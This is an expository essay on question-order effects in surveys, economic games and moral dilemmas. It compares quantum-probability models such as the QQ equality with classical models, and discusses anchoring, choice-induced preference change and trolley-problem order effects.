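In an invented example, 141 of 300 people think Clinton and Gore are both honest, 15 think only Clinton is, 84 think only Gore is, and 60 think neither is. A third of the people who trust only one man like their opinions to match, so after judging the first man, they change their mind about the second to agree. If the Clinton question comes first, 5 of the 15 who trusted only Clinton call both men honest, and 28 of the 84 who trusted only Gore call both dishonest. If the Gore question comes first, those 28 call both men honest, and the 5 call both dishonest.

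| | Clinton first, model | Clinton first, poll | Gore first, model | Gore first, poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 48.7% | 49.0% | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| Only Clinton is | 3.3% | 4.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Only Gore is | 18.7% | 17.7% | 18.7% | 19.9% |
| Neither is | 29.3% | 28.9% | 21.7% | 21.3% |

The fit is close because the numbers come from the poll. Still, this *matching model* has only four adjustable numbers (the sizes of three groups, and the share of people who like their opinions to match), and it has to reproduce six independent frequencies. Atmanspacher and Römer also count four adjustable numbers and six independent frequencies for the simplest general projection model. Everyone in the matching model has a definite opinion of both men at every moment.

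The projection model represents a person's state as an arrow and each answer as an axis. In this model, someone may have no opinion of Gore until the interviewer asks. *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology* points out that in the two-axis version, nobody can be certain of the answers to two questions at once if the questions don't commute. That is hard to believe of a voter who despises both Clinton and Gore. Versions with more dimensions can avoid this problem, because a plane or a larger space can then represent "yes", and the spaces for two answers can overlap.

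### The QQ equality

Wang and Busemeyer found that, under the projection model, the share of people who give matching answers (yes to both questions or no to both) must be the same whichever question comes first. This prediction holds for any starting arrow, any angles and any number of dimensions. They call it the *QQ equality*, after their "quantum question order" model.

The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Let P project an arrow onto "yes" to question A, let Q project it onto "yes" to question B, and let 1 leave it unchanged. Then 1 − P projects onto "no" to A, and 1 − Q onto "no" to B. Projecting onto the same space twice has the same effect as doing it once, so PP = P. But PQ and QP can differ, because the order of the projections can change where the arrow ends up.

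If a person says yes to A and then yes to B, her arrow goes through P and then Q, and the probability of this is the squared length of what remains. The combination PQP gives that squared length for any starting arrow. In the same way, (1 − P)(1 − Q)(1 − P) gives the probability of two noes. Multiplying this out, and using PP = P, gives

(1 − P)(1 − Q)(1 − P) = 1 − P − Q + PQ + QP − PQP.

Adding the term for two yeses cancels the PQP at the end:

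PQP + (1 − P)(1 − Q)(1 − P) = 1 − P − Q + PQ + QP.

Swapping P and Q leaves the right-hand side unchanged. The probability of matching answers is therefore the same in both orders.

The earlier two-game example illustrates this, with "cooperate" and the (4,6) offer counted as the two yeses. When the Prisoner's Dilemma comes first, 37.5% of players give two yeses and 37.5% give two noes, for a sum of 75%. When the Ultimatum Game comes first, the figures are 70% and 5%, which also add up to 75%, although total cooperation rises from 50% to 72%.

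In the Clinton-Gore poll, 77.9% of people gave matching answers when the Clinton question came first, and 77.5% did when the Gore question came first. The two percentages are this close partly by luck, because with about 440 people in each order, chance alone would usually produce a larger gap.

Wang and Busemeyer also interpret the equality psychologically. Their model contains an index of how similar the two "yes" answers are, from −1 to 1, which a researcher can calculate separately from each man's order effect. The equality holds exactly when the two calculations agree. For Clinton and Gore, the two values are .840 and .842. In the model, the similarity between the two men is therefore the same in both directions, and because it is high, each man's rating moved towards the other's.

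### How well the equality holds

The table shows the share of matching answers in the six data sets that Wang and Busemeyer first tested.

| Questions | People | Matching, questions in this order | Matching, reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, Gore | 879 | 77.9% | 77.5% |
| Gingrich, Dole | 814 | 59.7% | 59.4% |
| White hostility, black hostility (Gallup) | 945 | 82.1% | 80.2% |
| White hostility, black hostility (laboratory) | 224 | 64.7% | 72.2% |
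| Affirmative action for minorities, for women (laboratory) | 224 | 79.7% | 84.0% |
| Pete Rose, Shoeless Joe Jackson | 968 | 65.8% | 81.0% |

Only the baseball poll departs significantly from the equality, by 15 points. Wang and Busemeyer say their model predicts this failure because Gallup gave background information before each question. Moore had published the poll years earlier, so they were explaining a known result rather than forecasting it, but the explanation is reasonable. The two laboratory experiments are weak tests because, with 224 participants, a gap of ten points could easily be due to chance.

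The test by Wang, Solloway, Shiffrin and Busemeyer (2014) was much larger, with 70 national surveys and two laboratory experiments. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2015), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, list all 72 data sets and report that the equality held in them. Sixty-six of the surveys are Pew Research Center polls from 2001 to 2011, three are Gallup polls from Moore's article, and one is the abortion poll that Schuman and Presser reported. The baseball poll is not on the list.

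This is impressive because the prediction has no adjustable parameters. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, published in July 2026, makes the same point and describes the equality as confirmed in perception and memory tasks as well as attitude surveys. But the 72 data sets are fewer than 72 separate tests. Twenty-six of the Pew surveys ask the same two questions, about the president and the state of the country, and another 15 ask about the Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress. Any survey without an order effect also satisfies the equality automatically, because each pair of answers is then as common in one order as in the other.

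### Classical models that give the same equality

Wang and Busemeyer argued that models based on ordinary probability don't generally satisfy the equality. A Bayesian model can produce an order effect if the modeller treats "A came first" as a fact that changes the probabilities, but this only redescribes the result. In a *Markov model*, a person moves between definite states with fixed probabilities, and a move in one direction need not be as likely as the move back.

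"Not generally" still allows for particular classical models that satisfy the equality, such as the matching model. In the invented example, 234 of the 300 people give matching answers in either order, because the same 33 people with mixed views align their opinions whichever man they are asked about first. Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder (2018) also obtained the equality from classical models. Khrennikov and colleagues had already pointed out that projections are only one way to get it.

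A defender of projections can reply that the matching model satisfies the equality only because the same share of people with mixed views, a third, adjusts in each order. If half of them adjusted after judging Clinton but only a quarter after judging Gore, matching answers would be 84% in one order and 75% in the other. The projection model rules out such a result, so its prediction was riskier, and the fact that it held counts somewhat in the model's favor. But it is natural to assume that people are equally keen to be consistent whichever man they judge first.

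The matching model produces only what Moore called consistency effects, in which the gap between two totals narrows. A similar model can explain the additive effect in the poll on racial hostility. Suppose some people who would otherwise say no to both questions become more likely to say yes to whichever comes second. Each question's total then rises when it comes second, and the number of matching answers falls by the same amount in both orders. A contrast effect, in which the gap widens, is harder to explain, because the gap can't widen if each person's second answer depends only on her first answer and on what she would otherwise have said, and not on which question it is.

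The abortion questions are therefore a good test of the two kinds of model. In Schuman and Presser's poll, support for abortion when a married woman wants no more children was 13 points lower if the question about a serious defect came first, while support for abortion in the case of a defect barely moved. Suppose nobody accepts the married woman's reason but rejects the defect as a reason. Then asking about the defect first changes two yeses to one for about 13 people in a hundred, so matching answers fall by 13 points and the equality fails. The equality can hold only if at least six people in a hundred said yes to the married woman and no to the defect when the question about the married woman came first.

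The poll had only about 300 respondents, so even a ten-point departure from the equality could have gone unnoticed. The joint answers from Stark and colleagues' larger samples would test the equality much more stringently than another survey about the president.

### Stricter equations for the two-axis model

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues asked whether the simplest projection model, with one axis for each answer, could be enough. In that version, the two "yes" axes are as far apart as the two "no" axes, and each angle is the same in both directions, so four shares must be equal. In the Clinton-Gore poll they were as follows:

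- Of those who first called Clinton honest, 92% then called Gore honest.
- Of those who first called Gore honest, 74% then called Clinton honest.
- Of those who first called Clinton dishonest, 62% then called Gore dishonest.
- Of those who first called Gore dishonest, 89% then called Clinton dishonest.

These are far from equal. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues called the requirement the *Grand Reciprocity equations* and tested it on all 72 data sets, comparing the four shares in pairs and correcting for the number of comparisons. Sixty-five data sets failed at least one of the six comparisons, so the two-axis model was wrong for them, and half of all the data sets failed four or more. The seven that passed all six showed no order effect, so undisturbed fixed answers explain them as well as the two-axis model does.

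Supposing that people differ doesn't help, because the equations hold for each person, whatever her starting arrow, and they also hold for the population average, even if the angle between the axes varies from person to person.

Busemeyer and Wang replied that one-axis models are "toy" models for drawing diagrams, and that serious ones give each answer several dimensions. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues agree that their test does not rule out those models, but they object to adding dimensions merely because a simple version has failed. They argue that if "Clinton is honest" covers several more specific opinions, such as that he keeps his promises or tells the truth under oath, a modeller should say which ones. The strict equations would then apply to questions about those specific opinions, though they admit that the right questions may be hard to find.

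The Grand Reciprocity results count against the model that represents answers as arrows in a plane, at least for surveys, and the evidence for the QQ equality can't be used to defend it. Nobody has run the same test on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Ultimatum Game.

### Order effects and answers that survive

Khrennikov and colleagues proved in 2014 that a projection model can't produce an order effect if everyone who is asked question A, then B, then A again gives the same answer to A both times. Adding dimensions to the model doesn't solve this problem.

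In the core of the proof, a person says yes to A, which puts her arrow in the "yes to A" space. If she then says yes to B, Q moves the arrow. She is certain to say yes to A again only if the arrow is still in the "yes to A" space, where applying P again changes nothing. If this is true of everyone who says yes to A, then PQP = QP. Reversing the order of the factors leaves PQP unchanged but turns QP into PQ, so PQP = PQ as well. Therefore QP = PQ, which means the questions commute and their order makes no difference.

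Khrennikov and colleagues also considered a more general kind of quantum measurement that allows for noise. This didn't help, because any such measurement that always gives the same result when immediately repeated is an ordinary projection.

The proof is sound, but it matters only if people give the same answer when a question is repeated. Khrennikov and colleagues write that it "would be amazing" if the Clinton and Gore questions lacked this property, though they acknowledge that they know of no systematic study. They allow for exceptions, such as someone who wants a chocolate bar but may no longer want it after a question about losing weight. Basieva, Khrennikov and Ozawa (2020), in *Quantum-like modeling in biology with open quantum systems and instruments*, go further and treat repetition as a feature of the Clinton-Gore poll, although a split-ballot poll can't show whether people repeat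 their answers.

Their intuition does count against the two-axis model, in which the share of matching answers fixes the angle between the axes. If 78% of answers match, the model predicts that about 35% of people will change their answer about Clinton after a question about Gore, far more than most people would expect. A projection model with more dimensions can predict fewer changes, but it must still predict some.

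### The A-B-A experiment

Busemeyer co-wrote the 2014 proof. He and Wang then ran the A-B-A experiment described at the start, which used 12 pairs of issues, and participants' slider ratings of A did change.

We can conclude less about yes-or-no answers from the experiment than it seems. Busemeyer and Wang used a projection model for rating scales from *Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements*. The model works like anchoring and adjustment, in that the first rating gives the person a starting point and the next question shifts it. In this model, people often move along the scale but seldom cross the middle. Even with the largest disturbance that Busemeyer and Wang considered, only 10% switched between agreeing and disagreeing. So most people could give the same yes-or-no answer every time, as Khrennikov and colleagues expect, while a projection model still described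 the small changes in their ratings.

Random error does not easily explain why, in 10 of the 12 pairs, the rating of B correlated more strongly with the second rating of A than with the first. If each rating were a fixed opinion plus random error, neither rating of A should correlate systematically more strongly with the rating of B. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

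People therefore seem to have moved their view of A towards their answer to B. But the reminder of B in the second question about A may have prompted this shift. People also recalled the three-digit numbers almost perfectly, so the memory task may not have stopped them from remembering their first rating.

Busemeyer and Wang say that asking people A twice in immediate succession would distinguish their model from ordinary measurement error. Under their model, the two ratings would be exactly the same, while measurement error should make them differ. The experiment did not include this comparison, and exact repetition is a demanding prediction for a slider with 101 positions.

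### Models that allow both

Ozawa and Khrennikov kept the mathematics of quantum theory but replaced projections with a more general tool called a *quantum instrument*. In a projection model, a single operation determines both how likely an answer is and how giving it changes the person, whereas a quantum instrument lets the modeller specify the two separately. Two questions can then commute with respect to their answers even when the changes they cause do not commute.

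*Open systems, quantum probability and logic for quantum-like modeling in biology, cognition* (2023) reports that instruments can combine order effects with perfectly repeated answers, and that Ozawa and Khrennikov later added the QQ equality. The 2014 proof is therefore a problem for projections, not for quantum mathematics in general.

But the matching model has all three properties too, since people in it change only the opinion they haven't yet stated. Ozawa and Khrennikov's model relies on the same kind of adjustment, so it's unclear what the quantum part adds in this case, apart from a way to describe it in the same terms as other models.

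Instruments are also very flexible. In *Nondistributivity of human logic and violation of response replicability effect* (2022), Ozawa and Khrennikov used them to model cases in which people don't repeat their answers. A framework that can model both repeated and changed answers gains little support from either, unless it also predicts when each will happen. In 2025, Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues proposed adding people's memory of earlier answers to quantum models. This is a sensible step, but an ordinary model can include memory just as easily.

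### Could any survey rule out definite opinions?

Torres Alegre and Mora Jiménez try to distinguish mere order effects from what they call *genuine non-commutativity*. They worry that an order effect might disappear if researchers knew more about each person, so they count non-commutativity as genuine only if no model can reproduce the results by giving each person definite answers that questioning doesn't change. Their main test uses three questions, and the results pass if the average answer to question 2 depends on whether question 1 or question 3 came before it.

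They propose an experiment on how people judge their own thinking, but report no data. Participants would decide which way a cloud of dots is moving, then give two of three ratings: how confident they are, how likely they are to have made a mistake, and how strongly they feel they know what they saw. If the average mistake rating depends on which rating came before it, people don't have fixed ratings that are unaffected by the questions.

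Passing this test wouldn't rule out definite answers, as an example from Torres Alegre and Mora Jiménez shows. They represent a person as a point on a sphere, whose three coordinates give her ratings for three questions. Each question turns the sphere by 60 degrees around a different axis. From their chosen starting point, her rating for question 2 is 0.39 if question 1 came before it and 0.89 if question 3 did. This counts as genuine non-commutativity, yet the point always has three exact coordinates, so the person always has a definite answer to all three questions. Torres Alegre and Mora Jiménez acknowledge that their test can't show which assumption has failed, and they think the more natural explanation is that the questions disturb the answers.

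No set of survey answers could settle whether people have definite answers before they are asked. A person's state could include a record of every question she has heard and every answer she has given, together with a rule for what to say next. With a suitable rule, people like this could reproduce any results, including those of a projection model, and each of them would have a definite answer ready before every question. Physicists can test for fixed answers more strictly because they can measure two particles so far apart that neither measurement has time to affect the other. A pollster who asks one person two questions can't rule out that the first affected the answer to the second.

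Order effects therefore rule out fixed answers that questions don't affect, but people may still have definite opinions that questions change. A model with unlimited memory also predicts nothing until we specify its rule, so the useful comparisons are between specific models. For example, the matching model and the projection model both fit the Clinton-Gore poll, but they predict different results if the interviewer asks about the first name again. Everyone repeats their first answer in the matching model, while some people change theirs in any projection model that produces the order effect. A yes-or-no A-B-A test could distinguish the two, provided that one group answered the first question twice in a row and the experimenters could stop people from simply remembering their first answer.

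## Does a question reveal, build or change a preference?

A player might cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, offer (9,1) in an Ultimatum Game, and then defect in a second Prisoner's Dilemma. There are four main views of what a preference is, and each explains her switch differently.

On the *measurement-error* view, a respondent has a stored preference, and each answer reports it imperfectly. On the *discovery* view, which the economist Charles Plott put forward in 1996, she has a preference but doesn't fully know it. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, summarise this as the idea that people find out their true tastes through experience, but never completely. On the *construction* view, which Kahneman, Tversky and the psychologist Paul Slovic developed, she has no preference ready and puts one together as she answers. On the *change* view, she already had a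 preference, and answering altered it.

| View | Why she cooperates | Why she later defects | What to expect in a large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | By mistake, if she is really a defector | By mistake, if she is really a cooperator | As many people switch without an Ultimatum Game in between |
| Discovery | She hasn't yet worked out what she wants | Thinking about the offer made it clear to her | With practice, people settle on one answer and order stops mattering |
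| Construction | Trust happened to be on her mind | Her own stingy offer is on her mind | Irrelevant cues sway first answers, and practice needn't remove their effect |
| Change | She wanted to | Making the offer made her want to less | Even people with firm, long-held preferences switch |

More than one view could be right, because people may have a stored preference about chocolate but none about how to treat an anonymous stranger.

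### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

The best-known evidence that a question can build a preference comes from *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003). The researchers showed 55 business students six products with an average shop price of about $70, including a cordless keyboard and two bottles of wine. For each product, students first said whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

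The fifth of students with the highest numbers were willing to pay $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest numbers. Yet over 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. Ariely and colleagues call this *coherent arbitrariness*, because an arbitrary number (an *anchor*) shifts all the prices while their order stays sensible.

On one account, people start with a range of prices they would pay. Suppose a woman would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If someone asks whether she'd buy the ordinary bottle for $25, she could answer either way. Once she says yes, she must value the rare bottle at more than $25 to stay consistent. People who remember their earlier choices and avoid contradicting them will look consistent, so consistent choices don't prove that they had exact preferences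 to begin with.

Random error can't explain these results, because it would not correlate with social security numbers. But the students may have known too little about the products and taken the number as a hint, so Ariely and colleagues switched to an unpleasant noise, which people heard before pricing it. In one experiment, 90 students turned three digits of their social security number into a price (678 became $6.78) and said whether they would listen again for that sum. They then stated the least they would accept for listening to tones of three lengths. Those with above-median numbers asked for $5.76 on average, and the rest asked for $3.55.

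The same experiment produced an order effect, because some students priced the shortest tone first and others the longest.

| Length of tone | Average price, shortest first | Average price, longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

The two opening prices were fairly close, $3.78 and $5.16, although one tone was six times as long as the other. Students seem to have had little idea what either was worth. They then adjusted from their own first price, up for longer tones and down for shorter ones, so every tone ended up costing almost $2 more in one order than in the other. (This isn't quite an order effect in the strict sense. After each answer, students saw a randomly drawn price, and if it was higher than theirs, they heard the tone and earned the money.)

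The students may still have known how much they disliked the noise, and been unsure only what dollar value to put on it. When they ranked five minutes of it among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, neither the anchor nor the order made a detectable difference.

The effect also occurs without money. In another experiment, 59 people chose between the noise and a drink of Gatorade mixed with vinegar. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with an average of 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162 seconds. They had no settled exchange rate between two unpleasant experiences either. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma may similarly be sure that she likes both money and fairness but have no fixed rate for trading one against the other.

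Even so, coherent arbitrariness doesn't fit the player's behaviour very well. If her first answer had set a precedent, she should have cooperated again. Ariely and colleagues found that first answers have a lasting influence, in an experiment where 44 students priced three different noises. Half considered an anchor of 10 cents before pricing the first noise, 50 cents before the second and 90 cents before the third, and the other half considered the same anchors in reverse order. For the last noise, the students who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents and those who had started at 90 asked for 63, even though the first group had just considered 90 cents and the second group 10.

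Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues cite this research to support their model of indeterminate types. But in the simplest version of that model, each answer erases the effect of earlier ones. That is hard to reconcile with a first anchor that still has an effect after two more anchors.

Later research has questioned how large anchoring effects are. Maniadis, Tufano and List, in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), repeated part of the original work and warned against trusting striking first findings in general. According to the summary in *Maniadis, Tufano, and List (2014) on Anchoring Effects* (2015), they found some anchoring, but much less than the original study had. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones and that Maniadis and colleagues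 had misread them as a failed replication. The size of the effect matters because, if anchors move prices only slightly, people may have stored preferences that are just a little vague.

### Do order effects fade with experience?

A question can help someone discover what to choose without changing her tastes. MacIver, in *Order dependence in preference elicitation*, imagines a choice between $100 for certain and $200 if a huge logic puzzle has a solution. Finding a solution could take practically forever, so he takes the $100. But suppose someone first offers him $200 if one particular solution works. Checking it is just about worth the trouble, and it does work. When he then gets the original choice, he knows the puzzle has a solution and takes the $200. He wanted more money all along, and the earlier question led him to do a calculation he would otherwise have skipped.

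Similarly, making an ultimatum offer may lead a player to study the game's payoffs properly for the first time. If so, order effects should shrink with practice, as her choices improve, and with larger stakes, which should give her more reason to think.

The anchors in Ariely and colleagues' experiments did not fade in this way. In one experiment, students priced noises nine times, and heard a noise whenever their price was low enough. Those who started with a 50-cent anchor asked for 60 cents on average, while those who started with a 10-cent anchor asked for 40, and the gap showed no sign of narrowing. In the experiment with social security numbers, the sounds were ten times as long and the prices ten times as high, and the anchor still affected the prices people asked for.

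Trading in a market did not remove the anchor's effect either. In another experiment, 53 students bid in groups of six to eight, and the three lowest bidders in each round were paid the fourth-lowest bid to listen to the noise. Bids within each group grew more alike over nine rounds, but the high-anchor groups did not move towards the low-anchor groups. Someone watching only one group would have seen prices settle and might well have concluded that the bidders were discovering what the noise was worth to them.

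Someone who believes that people discover their preferences through experience can object that these sessions lasted about 25 minutes, and that the people who most needed experience got the least. In the nine-trial experiment, students with the high anchor asked for so much money that they heard only 2.8 noises on average, compared with 4.5 for those with the low anchor, so they had fewer chances to find out that they could bear the noise for less.

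The evidence from games is no clearer. Brosig-Koch and colleagues followed the same students for eight weeks, and Medda and colleagues compared veterans with novices, but neither team varied the order of the games, so neither could test whether an order effect shrinks with experience.

### Coming to like what you chose

The main evidence for change comes from *free-choice experiments*, which Sharot (2010) traces to the psychologist Jack Brehm in 1956. In a typical version, people rank fifteen art prints, choose between the ones they ranked seventh and ninth, and rank all fifteen again. The chosen print tends to rise and the rejected one to fall. Researchers call the sum of the two movements the *spread*. Lee and Holyoak (2023) note that most researchers explain it by cognitive dissonance. On this account, people feel uneasy about giving up something they liked, so they come to like it less.

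Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), argued that people whose preferences never change can produce the same pattern. They start with an experiment on four-year-olds by Egan, Santos and Bloom, retold here with fruit. A child rates an apple, a banana and a cherry equally, picks the apple over the banana, and then chooses between the banana and the cherry. Egan and colleagues expected half the children to pick the banana if the first choice had changed nothing. Only 37% did, so they concluded that rejecting the banana had made children like it less.

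But a child who rates three fruits equally may still slightly prefer some to others. There are six possible orders of preference, and picking the apple over the banana rules out three. That leaves apple-banana-cherry, apple-cherry-banana and cherry-apple-banana. The banana beats the cherry in only one of these, so if all six orders were equally common, a third of the children should pick the banana over the cherry. The observed 37% is close to that.

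Rankings have the same problem. In an invented example, 100 people each rank one print seventh and another ninth. For 75 of them, the true places are sixth and tenth. For the other 25, the print ranked seventh belongs in tenth place and the one ranked ninth belongs in sixth. Everyone chooses the print they really prefer, then ranks both correctly on the second attempt.

| Choice | People | Chosen print | Rejected print | Spread |
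|---|---|---|---|---|
| The print ranked seventh | 75 | Rises from 7th to 6th | Falls from 9th to 10th | 2 |
| The print ranked ninth | 25 | Rises from 9th to 6th | Falls from 7th to 10th | 6 |

The average spread is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3 places, although nobody's preferences have changed. The choice shows which way each person's first ranking was wrong, and the second ranking corrects it.

To measure this artefact, Chen and Risen had some people rank all the prints twice before choosing between the two they had first ranked seventh and ninth. The choice came after both rankings and couldn't have changed them, so any spread between the two prints in this group must come from what the choice reveals about existing preferences.

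| Average spread | Choice between the two rankings | Choice after both rankings |
|---|---|---|
| First study, 80 people | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second study, 100 people | 1.94 | 0.94 |

Much of the apparent change was therefore an artefact. The remaining difference could easily be chance in the first study, and it fell just short of significance in the second, where people expected to take home the print they chose. Alós-Ferrer and Shi show in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that Chen and Risen's general proof is incorrect as stated, though it holds in a particular case. The spread among people who chose last doesn't depend on the proof.

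Chen and Risen's experiments were also too small to rule out a real effect. The difference in their second study was about 0.38 standard deviations, and they would have needed nearly 110 people per group, rather than 50, to detect an effect that size reliably. Later controlled studies had mixed results. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports no sign of change. But *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pools 43 studies designed to avoid the artefact, with 2,191 participants. It reports an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations and no evidence that publication bias explains it.

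Choosing does seem to raise people's opinion of what they chose, but they could as easily be discovering or constructing a preference as changing one. In Chen and Risen's control group, people ranked the prints again before looking at the two side by side. The others looked at them side by side first, and may have noticed things they had missed. People may also have had no definite opinion about prints they ranked in the middle.

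When Alós-Ferrer and Granic removed the comparison of strengths and weaknesses, the effect disappeared. They first had people choose between a lottery and a plainly better or plainly worse one, so chance decided whether someone picked the first lottery or turned it down. In one case, the first lottery gave a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50. People then chose between the first lottery and a new one with different strengths. Among the 586 people in the analysis, those who had picked the first lotteries chose them again 6.05 times out of eight on average, and those who had turned them down chose them 6.02 times.

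This preregistered experiment, which used real money, is good evidence that merely choosing something doesn't make people want it more. It is weaker evidence about hard choices, because nobody feels uncomfortable about preferring a better lottery to a worse one, as a player might after keeping nine units out of ten.

### Answers people never gave

Researchers can also separate the effect of a choice from the preference behind it by misleading people about what they chose. In *choice-blindness* experiments, someone chooses between two options, such as photographs of two faces, and the researcher secretly swaps them with a card trick. Many people don't notice the swap and give reasons for choosing the face they actually rejected. Johansson (2013) found that these people's later preferences shifted towards the option they wrongly believed they had picked.

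Chen and Risen's artefact can't easily explain this, because the real choice revealed a preference for the other face. But people who miss the swap may have had hardly any preference. They would often choose differently the second time even without the swap, so a fair comparison has to allow for those changes.

The psychologist Daryl Bem suggested that we learn what we like partly by watching what we do, much as we judge other people. Alós-Ferrer and Granic illustrate this with a shopper who remembers buying a certain shampoo and concludes that she must like it, having forgotten that she was in a hurry that day. Our player may likewise look back at her (9,1) offer and decide that she isn't very trusting. If so, her willingness to cooperate depends on the offer she remembers making, and it should rise if an experimenter convinces her that she offered (4,6).

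### When choosing is part of the outcome

All four views assume that the player faces the same choice twice. In 1997 the economist Amartya Sen gave a reason to doubt this. Someone at a garden party is delighted if the host leads her to the most comfortable chair. If she has to choose for herself, she takes another, because she doesn't want to be a person who grabs the best seat. She likes the same chair best in both cases, but she also cares about how she came to sit in it, so being given the best chair and taking it are different outcomes to her.

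In the same way, defecting may mean something different to a player who has just made a stingy offer than to one who has not yet acted. Perhaps she cares about seeing herself as generous, and after the (9,1) offer she has less of that self-image to lose. Her preferences could then have stayed the same throughout, as long as they include preferences about her own conduct as well as the money.

Sen's explanation risks making fixed preferences impossible to disprove, because if every earlier question turns the next one into a new choice, nobody can ever be inconsistent. Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues object that it is often hard to justify treating two such situations as different. Sen's explanation is most convincing where we can say in advance what the chooser cares about and test it. For instance, an experimenter could let a computer make the (9,1) offer on the player's behalf, with the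 same payoffs. Her own act of choosing matters if she defects only after making the offer herself, but not if she defects equally often after the computer's offer.

### Telling the views apart

Chen and Risen's argument also applies to the two games. Suppose most of the players who cooperate at first and later defect had made the stingy offer of (9,1). This would not show that the offer changed them, because a player who offers (9,1) was probably less cooperative than average to begin with. Her first choice to cooperate is more likely to have been a slip, so she would be more likely to defect the second time even if the offer had no effect on her.

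The remedy, as in Chen and Risen's study, is to have some players make their offer only after facing the dilemma twice. If players who offer (9,1) switch just as often in this order as when the offer comes between the two dilemmas, the offer only revealed what they were like, as the measurement-error view holds. If they switch more often when the offer comes in between, making the offer affected their second choice.

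Retesting players a month later would help to separate discovery from the other explanations. A player who has discovered that she prefers to defect should still defect then, without playing another Ultimatum Game, and the order in which she first played the two games should no longer matter. If she was only responding to what was on her mind, she may well cooperate again. A lasting difference between people who played the games in different orders would count against discovery, but it could mean either that their preferences had changed or that they had built new ones and kept them.

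Construction and change are the hardest to tell apart, because both allow the second answer to be sincere and different from the first. They differ in whether the person already had a preference before the first question. If only people with no clear prior leaning switch, construction is the better explanation, but if committed cooperators switch too, their preferences have probably changed. None of the experiments on these two games recorded how firmly people held their preferences beforehand. A questionnaire a month earlier could measure this, although answering it might create the preference it was meant to record. Records of what people did in ordinary life, such as regular gifts to charity, would avoid that problem, but they are a less direct guide to how someone treats an anonymous partner.

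## Order effects in moral judgment

To test whether a question can change an existing preference, researchers need people who have already made up their minds. Professional ethicists are good candidates because many have taught and written about the same few dilemmas for years. If the order of two familiar cases still changes their answers, it is harder to argue that they had no opinion before the question.

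Most of the experiments use the *trolley problem*, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In the *Switch* case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the *Push* case, you can save the five only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, which kills him. People tend to approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man.

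### Which cases shift

In 1996, Petrinovich and O'Neill had about 60 people judge Switch and two medical cases. In one, a surgeon could save five patients by cutting up a healthy person for organs. In the other, a brain scan would save the five but kill the healthy person. On a scale from −5 (strongly disagree with acting) to +5 (strongly agree), Switch averaged 2.9 when it came first and 1.5 when it came last. Ratings of the medical cases hardly changed. A second experiment used Switch, Push, and a case in which pressing a button sends the trolley onto a bridge where one person is standing. Order affected ratings of Switch and the button case but not Push.

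Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, found this pattern by re-analysing data from Petrinovich and O'Neill, who had not drawn attention to it. They also cite an experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008), in which 94% of people found diverting the trolley acceptable when Switch came first, but only 78% did when it came after Push. Just under half accepted pushing the man, whichever case came first.

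Wiegmann and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 50 participants, most of them women, at the University of Göttingen. Participants judged five versions of a scenario in which Karl, a railway employee, can save three workers from a runaway train only by killing one stranger. The versions ran from Switch to Push, with three others in between (in one, Karl opens a trapdoor), arranged so that each differed as little as possible from its neighbours. Half the participants judged them in that order and half in reverse, and nobody could go back and change a rating. Another 100 students judged one case each.

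| Percentage who thought Karl should not act | Case judged alone | Switch first, Push last | Push first, Switch last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 80 | 76 | 80 |
| Trap | 40 | 52 | 80 |
| Redirect | 30 | 40 | 72 |
| Run Over | 10 | 32 | 72 |
| Switch | 15 | 32 | 68 |

Starting with Push led a majority to disapprove of every other case, while starting with Switch did not raise approval of Push. Individual answers followed the same pattern. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting Push, only three approved of Switch when they reached it. Of the 17 who began by approving of Switch, 11 disapproved of Push when they reached it.

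The percentages are rough. The groups in the first and second columns both judged Switch first, yet 15% disapproved in one and 32% in the other. But chance can't easily explain the larger gap between 32% and 68%.

### Why disapproval carries over more than approval

A norm of even-handedness, which explains some order effects in surveys, should produce movement in both directions. Someone who has just approved of killing one person to save several should find it awkward to object to Push. Ratings of Push also had plenty of room to rise, since they averaged 2.16 on a scale from 1 to 6.

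Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel they need a reason to forbid something but not to permit it. For example, a parent who tells a child not to play with knives has a reason ready, but parents don't feel they need a reason to let the child breathe. Someone who rejects Push may therefore adopt a rule such as "You must not kill an innocent person", which also forbids the action in every later case. Someone who approves of Switch has formed no rule to apply to later cases.

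Another explanation, which Lanteri and colleagues favour, is emotional. Pushing a man to his death arouses strong feelings, which keep judgments of Push steady and can influence later reasoning about Switch. Diverting a trolley arouses weaker feelings, so judging Switch first has less effect on judgments of Push. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiment could not separate them. A further experiment could do so by having people write down a reason for approving of Switch before they see Push. If the effect depends on forming a rule, people who write "save the greater number" should then be more tolerant of pushing the man.

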